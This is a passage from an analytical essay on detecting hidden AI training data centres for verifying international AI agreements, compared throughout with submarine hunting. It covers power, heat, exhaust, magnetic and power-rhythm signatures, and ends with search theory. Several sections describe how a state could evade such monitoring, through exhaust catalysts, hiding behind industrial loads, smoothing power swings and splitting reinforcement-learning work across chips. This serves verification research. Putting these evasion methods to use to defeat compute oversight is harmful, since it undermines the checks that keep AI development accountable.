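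The utility knows much more, but it may not tell anyone. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), a *Time* investigation, reports that xAI signed non-disclosure agreements with the Memphis utility and others before it built Colossus, and that a city council member learned of the project from the news. A foreign government would have to steal the utility's data or install its own sensors on the grid. Wasil and colleagues describe these as passive and active forms of energy monitoring.

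### One site in a national total

National electricity statistics are easier to obtain, but a single site is too small to affect them noticeably. Epoch AI equates 30 gigawatts with 2.5% of China's average generation, which puts the total at about 1,200 gigawatts. A 100 MW site is then

100 MW ÷ 1,200,000 MW ≈ 0.008%

or about a hundredth of one percent. The example run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s, at 420 to 620 MW, would account for no more than 0.05%. Parshall puts transmission losses at a few percent. If China loses 3%, that is 36,000 MW, or 360 times as much as the site uses. The best billing meters are accurate to about 0.1%, and 0.1% of China's total is still 1,200 MW.

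Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison can work when the suspected error is a percentage point or more, but it can't find one building.

The United States has tried to measure how much electricity is used on its own territory by cryptocurrency mines, which, like data centres, are warehouses full of computers that run day and night. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), by the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA), estimates that they use between 0.6% and 2.3% of national consumption. Average US demand is about 450,000 MW, so the gap between those two figures is about 7,600 MW, enough for 76 sites of 100 MW.

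The EIA identified 137 individual cryptocurrency mines but could establish the maximum power use of only 101, which totalled 10,275 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. It had locations for only 52, according to EUCI's *Facing a growing crypto-mining sector, the U.S. to require reports of power...* The EIA then began a compulsory survey of the miners and later discontinued it. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking as an option for the government. A foreign agency looking for a forbidden site in China would start with much less information than the EIA, which was counting mostly legal businesses in a country with good statistics.

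Local measurements can find far smaller loads. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from the utility, BC Hydro. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to 97 MW, almost exactly one 100 MW site. But it went to as many as 4,000 separate addresses, and Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro found them with an *energy balance*, which compares the power entering a line with the power that customers' meters record:

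missing power = power entering the line − metered use − expected losses

The utility made this comparison across about 9,000 measuring devices and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall tested the same principle on data from the Caltech campus in California. Comparing meters at several levels reduced the background to about 4 or 5 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt load switching on would stand out even during the day.

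An energy balance finds only unmetered electricity. If a data centre's owner pays the bill, the balance shows no gap, and the utility has to look for an unusual customer instead. Both methods depend on accurate utility records, so Parshall's conclusions apply to a government that searches its own territory and trusts its meters. A government that hides its own site can withhold or falsify those records.

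### A load that stays flat all night

An unusual customer would stand out by its pattern of use. Engineers describe this with the *load factor*:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Load factor is average power divided by peak power. It is 0.6 for a business that draws 10 MW for half the day and 2 MW for the rest, and 0.95 for a data centre that averages 9.5 MW and peaks at 10 MW. Training also makes the power swing within seconds, but hourly readings average out these swings.

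Few ordinary buildings have such a flat load. Among commercial buildings that use more than 50 kilowatts on average, Parshall counted those with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. There were 6 among 796 buildings with real meter readings, but only about 8 among 492,000 in a computer model of the country's building stock. If the metered share held across all 492,000, an inspector would have a list of about 3,700 buildings instead of eight. The longer list seems safer for planning because a model based on typical buildings is likely to miss unusual ones, though the metered buildings were a convenience sample and may not represent the country.

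Neither figure includes factories, which make up much of the background. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the sites with a large, continuous load. Cold stores, telephone exchanges and big hospitals also draw power continuously, mostly on a smaller scale. The background also includes ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. They conclude that at 10 MW the size of a load can't identify a site as an AI data centre.

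Sites with much larger loads are few enough to check one by one. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw 150 MW or more on average. They are refineries, steel mills, smelters, chemical complexes and chip factories, all in heavily documented industries. An inspector could compare each site's output with its electricity use and investigate, for example, a smelter that produces no metal. Crypto mines are harder to rule out this way because their only output is computation.

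The same fifty sites are also good places to hide a data centre. Parshall assumes that a data centre could go unnoticed behind the meter of a host that uses at least five times as much electricity, so a 150 MW smelter could mask 30 MW of computing. About half of these sites generate their own power. In the United States, an operator that diverted some of that power would have to explain a fall in the site's reported production or its sales to the grid. If a state arranged the diversion in its own country, outsiders would not see those reports.

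Wasil and colleagues suggest placing the data centre inside a power station, where it could take electricity before the power reaches the public grid. The EIA has studied a small, legal version of this. It was able to follow the output of five small American power plants where cryptocurrency was mined because it had figures for how much they generated.

### Hot turbines in Memphis

A data centre that generates its own power with simple gas turbines releases nearly three times as much heat as one on the grid. These turbines turn roughly 35% of the energy in their fuel into electricity. To produce 100 MW of electricity, they burn about 285 MW of gas, and most of the other 185 MW leaves in the exhaust. A site of this size also needs around 650,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, which usually requires a pipeline.

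xAI took this route at Colossus. In August 2024 the local utility could offer 50 MW, according to Chow, and xAI wanted three times as much. It brought in mobile gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW. A release by the Southern Environmental Law Center, *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number...* (2025), counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. The city's mayor replied that the turbines were a backup and that only 15 were in use.

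Ordinary photographs could not settle that dispute, because a turbine looks the same on or off. So in April 2025 the Law Center sent a photographer up in an aeroplane with a handheld thermal camera, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that the images showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 turbines.

This is much stronger evidence than a warm roof. Exhaust leaves a simple gas turbine at around 500°C, and metal at that temperature radiates about 44 times as much as ground at 27°C, a difference sunlight can't produce. The images therefore show that nearly all of the turbines were running or had run very recently, which is hard to reconcile with the mayor's figure of 15. If the turbines were all the same size and at full power, 33 of them would supply about 400 MW, but an idling turbine is hot too,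 so the images don't show how much electricity they were producing. The images also cover only the time of one flight.

Reporters repeated the method with a drone at Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines for Colossus 2. The site initially had 27 turbines with a combined capacity of nearly 500 MW, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. On 15 January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, drone images showed at least 15 still running, according to DroneXL (2026).

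A foreign state would need permission to send an aeroplane or a drone, but a thermal satellite with 3.5-metre pixels, like SatVu's, could probably do the same job. A 500°C exhaust stack is far brighter than the chillers that such a satellite can already distinguish. But in both cases, the people with the camera already knew where the turbines were.

### Nitrogen dioxide from orbit

The diesel sniffer let an aircrew find a submarine by following its exhaust upwind. The nearest modern equivalent is a satellite that measures nitrogen dioxide. In a hot flame, some of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine to form *nitrogen oxides*, or NOx, which include nitrogen dioxide. This gas absorbs blue light, so sunlight that has passed through it and reflected off the ground contains less blue. Researchers use the missing light to calculate the *column*, the number of nitrogen dioxide molecules above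 each square centimetre of ground. The method depends on the weather, as the sniffer did, and it works only by day.

NASA's TEMPO instrument makes this measurement over the United States every daylight hour. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, about 20 times the area of the Southaven turbine site, so no image shows the turbines. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) therefore recovered the turbines' plume statistically. They rotated cloud-free images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged them over two weeks at a time. The plume built up along one line, while other variations tended to cancel. They then subtracted the pattern measured before the turbines arrived.

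To turn the plume into an emission rate, they added up the nitrogen dioxide in a slice across it and multiplied by the wind speed:

NOx per hour = nitrogen dioxide per metre of plume × wind speed × 1.38

The factor of 1.38 accounts for NOx in forms other than nitrogen dioxide. For example, if each metre of plume holds 20 grams of nitrogen dioxide and the wind carries it 18,000 metres an hour, that is 360 kg of nitrogen dioxide an hour, or about 500 kg of NOx. Gauld and colleagues tested the method on seven power plants with instruments in their chimneys and found that its results were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they scaled up their figures for Southaven.

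A plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 kg an hour. By August the site had 69 turbines, and WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reports that the turbines produce more NOx than any facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas.

### Can a satellite isolate one plant?

The pixels alone could not show which plant was responsible, because another gas-fired power station, owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, stands 1.5 kilometres from the turbines. Gauld and colleagues could rule it out because it reports its emissions, which were only about 20 kg an hour. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center created a cross-state...* that this station and another one nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to explain the increase. A country with a secret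 site may not publish such figures.

At the older Colossus site, researchers from the University of Tennessee had less success. Their analysis for *Time* found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels right around the data centre were 79% higher than before June 2024, but the average for the area was only 3% higher. They attributed the change jointly to the data centre and the nearby Allen power plant, which had also been running more.

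Qiang and colleagues also tested whether a search could find the Southaven turbines without being given their location. They scanned the contiguous United States for places where nitrogen dioxide had risen in 2026 compared with the two previous years and had stayed high for several months. They ran the search on data for April to July with many different settings. Southaven ranked first or second every time, and whenever it ranked second, a wildfire in Colorado ranked first. For August and September, Southaven ranked first among 227,072 locations.

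This is the closest anyone has come to the controlled test that the other methods lack, and it went well. Still, the researchers knew the answer when they designed the search, and they were looking for an exceptionally dirty site. TEMPO doesn't cover China, but GEMS, a South Korean instrument, makes similar hourly measurements over East Asia, including much of China. Where there is no hourly coverage, a searcher would depend on instruments in lower orbits. One of them, Europe's TROPOMI, passes over once a day and has larger pixels, although it also ranked Southaven first among 656 urban locations in the United States. The search would also have flagged any other large new source of exhaust. By mid-2026, companies had plans for 189 gigawatts of gas-fired power for American data centres, so there may soon be many such sources.

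Detection also took months. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and Gauld and colleagues could see a plume four months later. The method that Qiang and colleagues used would not have given a clear result until May 2026. A 90-day training run could be over by then.

The two studies treated calm hours in opposite ways. Gauld and colleagues discarded hours with wind below 3 metres a second, because they needed the wind to carry the plume in a clear direction. Qiang and colleagues got about three quarters of their signal from such hours, when the gas built up around the turbines instead of blowing away.

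### Exhaust that a catalyst can remove

Qiang and colleagues calculate that their method could detect about 100 kg of NOx an hour at Southaven, or 150 kg if it had to succeed four times in five. These figures are for a known location with four months of data, so a blind search would probably need more. The amount of electricity generated at these emission rates depends on whether the turbines have *selective catalytic reduction*, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that converts NOx into nitrogen and water. They estimate that a turbine emits 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour without it and 0.04 kg with it.

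| Power from gas turbines | NOx without catalysts | NOx with catalysts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 46 kg an hour | 4 kg an hour |
| 500 MW | 230 kg an hour | 20 kg an hour |
| 1,000 MW | 460 kg an hour | 40 kg an hour |

A site without catalysts would have to generate roughly 220 to 330 MW to be detectable, and one with catalysts 2,500 MW or more. The example run on H100s would therefore be visible only if its owner used turbines without catalysts. The same run on newer chips, at around 100 MW, would not be visible either way. Gauld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Southaven. The permanent power plant that xAI is building there will have catalysts on all 41 turbines and should emit about 47 kg an hour, too little for them to detect.

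An owner could cheaply hide the NOx in the exhaust by fitting catalysts to the turbines. Qiang and colleagues put the cost of catalysts on new turbines at about $13,100 to $14,300 for each tonne of NOx removed. That is about $5 million a year for 100 MW, which is very little compared with the price of the chips. An owner can order turbines with catalysts already fitted, whereas Soviet engineers needed years to make their submarines quieter. The stacks would still be hot, so an observer could still count them with a thermal camera.

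Exhaust is also a poor measure of a site's size. Qiang and colleagues estimate from operating records that the Southaven turbines emitted about 216 kg of NOx an hour between April and July 2026. That is a quarter of the figure Gauld and colleagues derived from satellite data for roughly the same months. Gas delivery records support the lower estimate, but only if the turbines make as much NOx from each unit of gas as assumed. Either these turbines are dirtier than the ones engineers have tested, or the satellite method, which Gauld and colleagues calibrated on isolated power plants, overestimates emissions in a city. The disagreement has little effect on the detection limit in megawatts, because if the turbines emit four times as much NOx, the smallest detectable emission is also four times as large. But an analyst estimating a site's power from its plume could be wrong by a factor of four,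 or by a factor of more than ten if they didn't know whether the site had catalysts.

Fuel may be the better guide to a data centre's size. The operator at Southaven booked more pipeline capacity on 7 May 2026, the same month the turbines reached 1,500 MW. Qiang and colleagues could see the booking because American pipeline companies publish bookings and daily deliveries. Elsewhere, a searcher might have to rely on photographs of a new pipeline.

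### Sites with no exhaust of their own

A data centre that runs on grid power normally gives off no exhaust, much like a nuclear submarine. xAI's Colossus has already switched from turbines to the grid. Once its first new substation supplied 150 MW, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would remove some of the turbines within two months and use the rest only until a second substation was ready, then keep them as backup. A searcher who started looking for exhaust after the switch would have missed it, although the data centre was as busy as ever. The power stations that supply the grid produce more exhaust as a result, but they also serve millions of other customers.

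Most grid-fed sites keep backup diesel generators that run only during tests and power cuts. According to Epoch AI, the plans for one of the data centres that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of them. A blackout would force them all to start, much as an empty battery forced a diesel submarine to raise its snorkel, and a satellite passing over at the time might detect their hot exhaust. A searcher can't count on that, but it would be worth looking at suspected sites after any regional power failure.

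A small nuclear reactor would provide power without exhaust or a grid connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so covert generation on the scale of a large data centre may be possible. But the reactor would add its own waste heat, and the owner would have to hide a nuclear plant as well as a data centre.

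### Why a magnetic detector would not help

The enormous electric currents that supply a data centre produce magnetic fields, but these fields largely cancel, which makes the site a harder target for the submarine hunters' magnetic detector than the size of the currents suggests. Nearly all large loads receive their power through three wires, and the currents in them rise and fall 120 degrees out of step with one another. When the current in one wire is at its peak, the other two each carry half as much in the opposite direction, and the three currents always add up to zero. Their fields would cancel completely if the wires were in the same place, but the wires hang a few metres apart, so some field remains.

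Far from the line, the fields are

one wire: 2 × 10^-7 × current ÷ distance

three wires side by side: 2 × 10^-7 × 1.73 × current × spacing ÷ distance²

Supplying 100 MW at 115,000 volts takes about 500 amperes in each wire. With the wires 4 metres apart, the formulas give these values:

| Distance | One wire alone | Three-phase line |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1,000 nanotesla | 70 nanotesla |
| 1 km | 100 nanotesla | 0.7 nanotesla |
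| 10 km | 10 nanotesla | 0.007 nanotesla |
| 500 km (a low orbit) | 0.2 nanotesla | 0.000003 nanotesla |

A satellite's own electronics would mask a field this weak. The real field would be weaker still, because the formula assumes a line that runs straight for hundreds of kilometres. The three currents never balance perfectly, but the small surplus flows back through the ground or a fourth wire, so its field mostly cancels at a distance too.

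The submarine detector would also be unsuitable, because it measured changes over about ten seconds in a steady field, whereas the field of a power line reverses 100 or 120 times a second. An instrument tuned to the mains frequency would pick up the line, along with every other power line, factory and house in the area. If it could detect 1.2 nanotesla, the signal that Schluckebier's operator needed, its range would be about 760 metres, which is close enough to see the pylons.

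The building's steel has a steady magnetic field, as a submarine's hull does, but so does the steel in every warehouse. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, the field from even Schluckebier's 4,000-ton submarine would be only about half a billionth of a nanotesla.

Magnetic sensing might still be useful at the end of a search, where it also worked best at sea. Koopmanschap and Barten regard electromagnetic, sound and vibration sensors as tools for confirming a suspicion, because somebody has to place them near the site. They see the most promise in vibration sensors for underground facilities, where cameras are useless, although an owner could cushion the machinery. A magnetometer beside the supply line could reveal how much power the site draws, which a photograph can't. At 50 metres, the line in this example produces about 280 nanotesla when the site draws 100 MW and about 140 when it draws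 50 MW, so someone outside the fence could work out the site's electricity use if they knew the voltage and the spacing of the wires.

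## Can an outside observer tell training from other computing?

A data centre training a forbidden model can look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, and may use as much electricity each hour. The clearest physical difference is how their power use changes from second to second.

### Thousands of chips in step

In a large training run, each chip processes its own share of a batch of examples and works out how the weights should change. The chips then have to combine their results before any can start the next batch. They draw close to their maximum power while they calculate and close to idle power while they exchange data, and they all switch between the two at nearly the same moment.

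Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have studied these power swings because they can damage the power grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes power readings from a large training job on H100s. The swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second. At the largest sites, they can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

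A rough calculation gives the same range. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for server racks, an H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate. At the chip's maximum draw of 700 watts, that is a drop of 560 watts. If all 320,000 chips in the example run of 10^27 FLOP paused together, the site's demand would fall by about 180 MW.

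Power dips for longer when the chips stop to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It drops steeply and returns tens of seconds later, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). A hardware failure can also stop the whole job, as happened about every three hours during Meta's Llama 3 training run.

Serving users, which engineers call *inference*, lacks this common rhythm. Requests arrive at random, and servers that answer different customers don't wait for each other, so the fluctuations in their power use mostly cancel. If 10,000 servers each fluctuate by 1 kilowatt, the total swings by 10 MW when they move in step, but by only about √10,000 × 1 kilowatt, or 0.1 MW, when they fluctuate independently.

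### A tone that wanders

The training cycle produces a tone at around one hertz, much as a submarine's propeller produces a tone. Narrowband analysis should be able to pick it out of a noisy power record, but its frequency varies because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips overheat or get held up by congested network links.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, dealt with this by borrowing a line tracker from passive sonar. Their program cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

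score = (total brightness along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Brightness is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a frequency's strength and the typical strength in that frame. One step is a sixteenth of a hertz. A tone that stays at one frequency and is 2.7 times the typical strength scores about 1. In one simulated record of a site serving users, the best path through the noise scored 0.73, below the 0.91 needed for an alarm.

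The tracker outperformed older methods in simulation. A standard test for a fixed tone found 98% of training runs when the tone held steady, but 23% when it wandered by 0.4 hertz. The tracker found every run in both cases.

Analysts could identify a submarine's class from its tones, but the rhythm of a training run depends on the model, the chips and the network, and there is no catalogue to match it against. The rhythm shows that many chips are working in step, but not what they are training or whether the training is allowed. It could still help rule out bitcoin mines, a common false alarm, because their machines don't need to pause together. But Kimpson and colleagues warn that some large batches of inference, and the chips' own power controls, can produce a similar cycle.

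### Who could record the swings

*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centres and grids together, reports that the step changes in the computers' power draw also appear at the substation and the grid connection. A grid operator or an inspector with a sensor on the supply cable could record them there.

Ordinary meters would miss them, because a meter that averages over a whole cycle records no change. For a cycle of frequency f and an averaging time τ, the share of the swing that survives is

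share = |sin(πfτ)| ÷ (πfτ)

When power draw rises and falls once a second, a meter that averages over half a second records 64% of the swing, and one that averages over a full second records none of it. A 15-minute billing meter would reduce a 30 MW swing to 11 kilowatts at most. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that the meter must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Such equipment is modest, but the utility would have to install it deliberately, and a state hiding its own site would not share the readings.

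A satellite can't measure a site's electric current, and the cooling system smooths out changes in its heat output. If a 100 MW site drops by 30 MW for a third of a second, it releases 10 million joules less heat. In a cooling loop with 100 cubic metres of water, that lowers the temperature by about 0.02°C. A thermal camera that passes over at noon and midnight can't follow a cycle that short.

Someone just outside the fence might do better. A magnetometer 50 metres from the 100 MW supply line would show the magnetic field dropping from about 280 to 196 nanotesla each time the load fell by 30%. The load swings may also be measurable at a neighbour's wall socket, since NVIDIA says that sudden load changes can reach other grid customers as voltage spikes or sags. No published test seems to show whether either method would work.

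### From one chip to a whole site

Two 2026 studies tested programs that learned from labelled examples to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the cables that power a single H200 chip.

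Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave the program no examples of forbidden work. The inspector first records the chip doing its declared work, and the program later flags anything that doesn't match that recording.

| Study | Sensor | Data | Main result | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from inside the chip, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
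| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the chip's power cables | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on the chip's power cables | 23.4 hours from one H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for the whole site | Simulated | At least 96% detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

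The best results come from sensors that need the most access. The operator's own software passes on the chip readings and could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on tamper-proof hardware that doesn't yet exist. Someone must fit and guard the probes inside the building. Only the line tracker could work at the edge of a site, but it has never been tested on a real site because owners don't share such measurements. Its creators also wrote their own model of inference power and have not checked it against real readings.

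Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could ignore most of these, because a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips at the same time.

Kimpson's method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When the recording left out the chip's idle state, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so the inspector would know something was wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Testing the monitor with known training exposes only some of these failures.

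The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The two that worked best against the line tracker required 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same result, though the researchers measured this on a very small model.

Network measurements have no comparable accuracy figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, but lists the analysis of that data as an unsolved problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the network instead. A group of 128 chips could have an outside connection fast enough to send text to users but too slow to exchange weight updates with other groups. Inspectors would then need to check the cables rather than interpret network measurements.

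### Smoothing for the grid

An honest operator has good reasons to remove the swings. A load that pulses at the natural vibration frequency of a power station or long transmission line can damage it. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation of about 200 MW that stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. Some utilities therefore limit how much a customer's load may vary at frequencies between 0.1 and 20 hertz.

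Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the power swings. Software can give idle chips meaningless calculations to do, the chips can enforce a minimum power level themselves, or batteries in the racks can absorb the swings. In a simulation, setting the minimum at 90% of maximum power raised energy use by 10.5%. Batteries waste much less energy but cost more to install.

The software method already works on a large scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used it on a 150 MW cluster of about 83,000 chips, where it "completely mitigated" the pulses from training and reduced performance by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar system for Oracle's cloud.

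Data centre owners are smoothing their power loads for reasons other than hiding, unlike the Soviet Navy, which quietened its submarines to avoid detection. A flat load would therefore not be suspicious, which is a serious objection to finding training from a site's power.

Kimpson and colleagues accept that enough storage would erase the signal, and suggest placing the meter between the batteries and the chips. That wouldn't help against Meta's method, which smooths the load inside the chips. They did simulate raising the power between bursts of calculation, and the tracker still found every run. Both results may hold, because Meta's engineers needed to make the swings safe for the grid, not undetectable. A ripple of 1 MW on a 150 MW load could be safe for the grid and still be detectable. Testing this would require running the tracker on readings from a smoothed cluster.

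### Training that spends its time writing

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users. If writing them takes four fifths of a project's computing, only the remaining fifth has the rhythm of ordinary training.

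The recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson contain no reinforcement learning, so the detection accuracy they report may not carry over to it. Detection may still work on a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is easiest to recognise by the weight update at the end of each step, and reinforcement learning also needs weight updates. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference on the same chip, including some that lasted only five seconds. But a developer can generate the model's attempts on one set of chips and update the weights on another, so that most of the site would look like an ordinary chatbot service.

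A rule that covers only conventional training would miss much of this work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on a model's initial training but says that agreements may later have to cover inference and post-training.

### What inspectors could settle

The writers on verification don't expect outside sensors to do all of this. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four checks:

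- that declared computing really was what the owner said it was
- that it complied with the rules
- that declared sites did no large amount of extra computing
- that there are no large undeclared collections of chips

The studies of power readings mostly help with the third check. Searching for heat, cooling towers or exhaust helps only with the fourth, which doesn't require knowing what the chips are doing, because an undeclared site is itself a violation.

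A satellite image would usually provide only a suspicion, because the building might be a bitcoin mine. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, and then demanding that the owner pause the computers. If the state refuses to cooperate, other states could presume a violation, as they do under nuclear agreements. Inspectors who are let into the building can count the chips, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says they could start doing immediately.

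Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would ideally cover all four checks. If one layer failed, the others could still catch a violation.

| Layer | At declared sites | Against undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their work | Chips refuse work that breaks the rules |
| Network taps | Compare data between chips with the declared work | Sealed servers refuse work that breaks the rules |
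| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Compare power use with the declared work | Inspectors follow chips from factory to destruction |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report false declarations | Staff report hidden sites |
| Interviews | Questions expose inconsistent accounts | Questions expose inconsistent accounts |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Spies and intercepted messages |

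Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers. They rely mainly on people and on control of the chips to rule out hidden sites. The first three layers need years of development.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing a site could hide. This weakens the plan to estimate a site's total computing from its power use and check that declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Inspectors can tighten this limit by re-running samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

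A cheat has to defeat only one of the four checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but searchers would find only 40% of hidden sites, a well-informed cheat would build a hidden site, and the system would have about a 40% chance of catching the violation.

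## What changes because a data centre cannot move?

A navy that loses contact with a submarine has to search an area that grows every hour, because the submarine keeps moving. A data centre stays where its owner built it, so searchers can take months over the same ground and go back to old photographs of it. But the owner can also spend years choosing and disguising the site, on land that foreign aircraft may not fly over. Search theory shows how much the searcher gains, and the record of hidden nuclear plants, which also stayed in one place, gives some idea of the owner's advantage.

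### A search area that grows

During the Second World War Bernard Koopman, a mathematician working for the US Navy, derived the basic formula for a random search:

P = 1 − exp(−2RvT ÷ A)

P is the chance of finding the target, R the sensor's range, v the searcher's speed, T the search time and A the area that contains the target. exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. A moving sensor sweeps a strip 2R wide and vT long, so the strip's area is 2RvT.

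The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula by cutting the searcher's path into n short pieces, scattered independently over the area. Each piece sweeps an area of 2RvT ÷ n, so its chance of missing the target is 1 − 2RvT ÷ (nA). The search fails only if every piece misses, so its chance of failing is the product of these n chances, which approaches exp(−2RvT ÷ A) as n grows. The derivation assumes that the target stands still, that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and that the sensor detects everything within R and nothing beyond.

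A submarine breaks the first assumption. Hohzaki and Washburn (2001), in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, use a typical aircraft that flies at 100 knots and sweeps a strip two nautical miles wide, or 200 square nautical miles an hour. Suppose it arrives three hours after a submarine last showed itself. At 10 knots the submarine could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles, an area of

π × 30² ≈ 2,800 square nautical miles

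The aircraft starts with about a 7% chance per hour of finding the submarine. Three hours later, the circle the submarine could be in is four times as large, so the chance is below 2% per hour.

Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, gives a formula that adds up these shrinking chances:

P = 1 − exp[−(2Rv ÷ πu²) × (1/t₁ − 1/t₂)]

Here u is the submarine's speed, and t₁ and t₂ are the hours from the last sighting to the start and end of the search. As the search goes on, 1/t₂ approaches zero and the total chance of finding the submarine levels off. The table compares this submarine with an object that stays somewhere in the original 2,800 square nautical miles.

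| Hours of searching | Chance of finding the submarine | Chance of finding the stationary object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 15% | 51% |
| 24 | 17% | 82% |
| No limit | 19% | Approaches 100% |

Searching for this submarine forever gives no better chance of finding it than searching for the stationary object for three hours. An aircraft that arrived after one hour instead of three would have a 47% chance of eventually finding the submarine, which is why navies wanted fast cues. A magnetic detector with a range of 376 metres, flown at 180 knots, would have at most a 7% chance after a three-hour delay, however long the search lasted.

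Washburn tested the formula on officers studying at the US Naval Postgraduate School, who chased each other across a screen with joysticks. The results fitted the formula reasonably well in three of the four set-ups. In the fourth, the pursuers did worse than it predicted. One pursuer flew outward spirals for several rounds before realising that the evader had gone back to the centre and stopped there.

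The submarine in the table would have to be nuclear-powered. In Hohzaki and Washburn's model, a diesel submarine's full battery lasts 2.3 hours at 15 knots, and their figures imply about nine hours at 10 knots. Once the battery is empty, the boat can barely move until it recharges, so the circle almost stops growing.

The search area for a hidden data centre may be a whole country. China covers 9.6 million square kilometres, about 1,000 times the area of the three-hour circle. A submarine travelling at 10 knots would take about four days to make its search area that large. A search on land can therefore start with much more area to cover, but that area doesn't grow. At Stanford HAI's rate of 100 square kilometres per person per day, 500 analysts could look at images of all of China once in a little over six months. Any land they ruled out in the first week would stay ruled out unless somebody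 started building there later.

A stationary target also lets the searcher work more efficiently. An aircraft flying a random path covers some ground more than once, so if it sweeps an area equal to the whole search area, it finds its target only 63% of the time. Flying perfectly spaced parallel strips would find it 100% of the time. According to the Coast Guard's manual, real searches at sea usually fall between these two figures, because crews drift off course and the target can move into a strip they have already swept. Satellites photograph the ground in strips whose positions are known precisely, with almost no gaps. The main uncertainty is then whether an analyst would recognise the site.

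### Months of measurements and years of photographs

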